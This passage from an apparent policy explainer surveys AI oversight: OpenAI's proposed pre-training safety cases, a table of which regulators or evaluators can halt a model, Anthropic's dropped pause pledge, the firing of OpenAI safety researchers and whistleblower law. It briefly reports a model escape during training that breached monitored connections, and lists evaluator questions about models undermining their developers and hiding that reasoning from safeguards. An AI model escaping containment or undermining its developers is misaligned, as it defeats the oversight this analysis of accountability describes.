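The safety case that OpenAI proposed on 28 September would add a much earlier check, before a training run continues. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training", then breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains what would disprove them. In this example, the smaller claims might be that every outside connection is closed or monitored, and that somebody will stop the run within an hour of an alert. A critic can then challenge a particular step. The escape on 20 September would have disproved the claim about connections, however good the rest of the argument was.

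Apollo will examine four claims of this kind at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI restarted its training three days after making the proposal. By November it had some safety-case documents to show Transluce. But unlike in aviation, no authority can reject OpenAI's safety case.

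### Who could order a stop

| Check | Who inspects | What they may see | Internal use covered? | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and source code | Partly, and perhaps not at all for a model never meant for sale | The Commission can take a model off the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody; the state receives reports | What the company writes about itself | Yes | No, but the state can seek fines |
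| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A state office oversees what companies file | Mainly the company's own reports | Largely as in California | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | What the annual audit requires | As far as the audit's scope includes it | Not the auditor |
| California, SB 813 | A state-approved auditor, if the company hires one | What the audit contract allows | Only if the contract includes it | No |
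| California's lawsuit | A judge | Evidence that the parties produce | Yes | Possibly, if the state wins |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR, and others with less access | For METR, nearly what a risk assessor on the staff sees | Yes | Only Anthropic |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four organisations | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, for chosen questions | Only OpenAI |
| White House Accord | An auditor whom the company hires | Internal controls and monitoring | Yes, as part of training and deployment | Only the company and its board |
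| Safety case before training | OpenAI, with some outside review | The argument and its evidence | Yes | Only OpenAI |

METR's team at Anthropic has the best view of internal deployment but can't stop anything. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but its authority is least certain over models that never go on sale. A California judge could perhaps reach both the models that are sold and those that aren't, but only after a lawsuit that may take years.

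Publication can still put pressure on a company. If METR reported that Anthropic was ignoring a serious danger, customers, investors and California Attorney General Rob Bonta would all read it. Publication works only if the report comes out in time and the company has not redacted the part that matters.

### Promises that changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of a more dangerous model if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

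Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses influence and the chance to study the most advanced models. The company now publishes its safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

Critics answered that a promise to pause is only useful when the company has something to lose by pausing. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition could also keep every company from pausing if they all adopt it. Suppose four companies are within three months of one another, and each will pause only if it has a clear lead. None has one, so none pauses, even if all four believe their models are unsafe.

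Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause achieves little if it lasts for years and nobody follows. A short pause is different, since OpenAI remained one of the leaders after its pauses in August and September. Amodei's September essay also called for industry-wide coordination, which fits Anthropic's reasoning. But Anthropic had made the old promise itself and could withdraw it without anyone's permission. Altman's promise of employee-like access shrank within about two months.

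### Employees who report problems

Employees can often see what evaluators can't. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace the development of AI. By autumn the number was about 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading laboratories. The letter shows that more than a few employees were concerned, but it asked the government to act because signatures give employees no power over a training run.

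A few months later OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

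OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the company as saying the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the firings, its remaining staff now have cause to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

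SB 53 protects whistleblowers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting that the company is breaking the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

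METR is not on the law's list of those to whom an employee may safely report. The threshold is also high, since the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thinks the monitors miss too much might not be able to show a risk that large. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but its protection also depends on what the Act forbids.

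A state could add approved evaluators to the list without letting employees publish trade secrets, because the evaluators already have to keep those secrets confidential. Until then, evaluators can make their own contracts safer for staff, for instance by insisting on private interviews, as METR has proposed.

### Arguments against stronger checks

Inspections cost small companies proportionately more. A yearly audit that took $5 million in fees and staff time (an assumed figure) would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but a company with $20 billion only 0.025%. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. The $500 million thresholds in the state laws address much of this problem by exempting small developers. SB 813 also directs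 the agency to accept existing audits where it can, so that companies don't pay twice for the same work.

Evaluators can also leak secrets or have them stolen. An evaluator that works for several developers holds information that each would like to have about the others. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to keep model designs on the company's computers and to separate the teams that inspect different companies, as METR does for Anthropic. They are a weaker reason to hide how often a monitor failed, because a rival gains little from that number and the public needs it.

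When a company pays its own auditor, it creates a conflict of interest that no contract removes entirely. SB 813 lets auditors charge the companies they assess market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. METR has raised about $71 million in funding commitments, which makes it easier to displease a developer, but it still needs developers to give it access. A state could collect a levy from all large developers, assign each one an auditor and rotate the auditors every few years. Developers would still fund the audits but could no longer choose a more lenient auditor.

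Stronger enforcement would also give governments some of the power that companies lose. An official who can withdraw a model might spare a company that supports her party, or threaten one that refuses to build surveillance tools. Even an honest order could do harm. If the Commission withdrew the model behind the online shop's coding agent, the shop would lose the model just as it would if the supplier cut it off. The White House has already brought investigation and policymaking close together, since Ferguson's agency is investigating the AI companies while he serves as a vice chair of the task force considering how liability law should apply to them.

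The power to stop a model is narrower than the power to direct one, though. An official who can only order a pause can't make agents delay benefit payments or search for political opponents. A law can also separate the people who inspect from those who decide, require officials to publish their reasons, and let a pause lapse after, say, 30 days unless a court extends it. The EU has only part of this arrangement. The Commission both investigates and fines, but the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. In California, Bonta has to convince a judge before he can force OpenAI to change anything.
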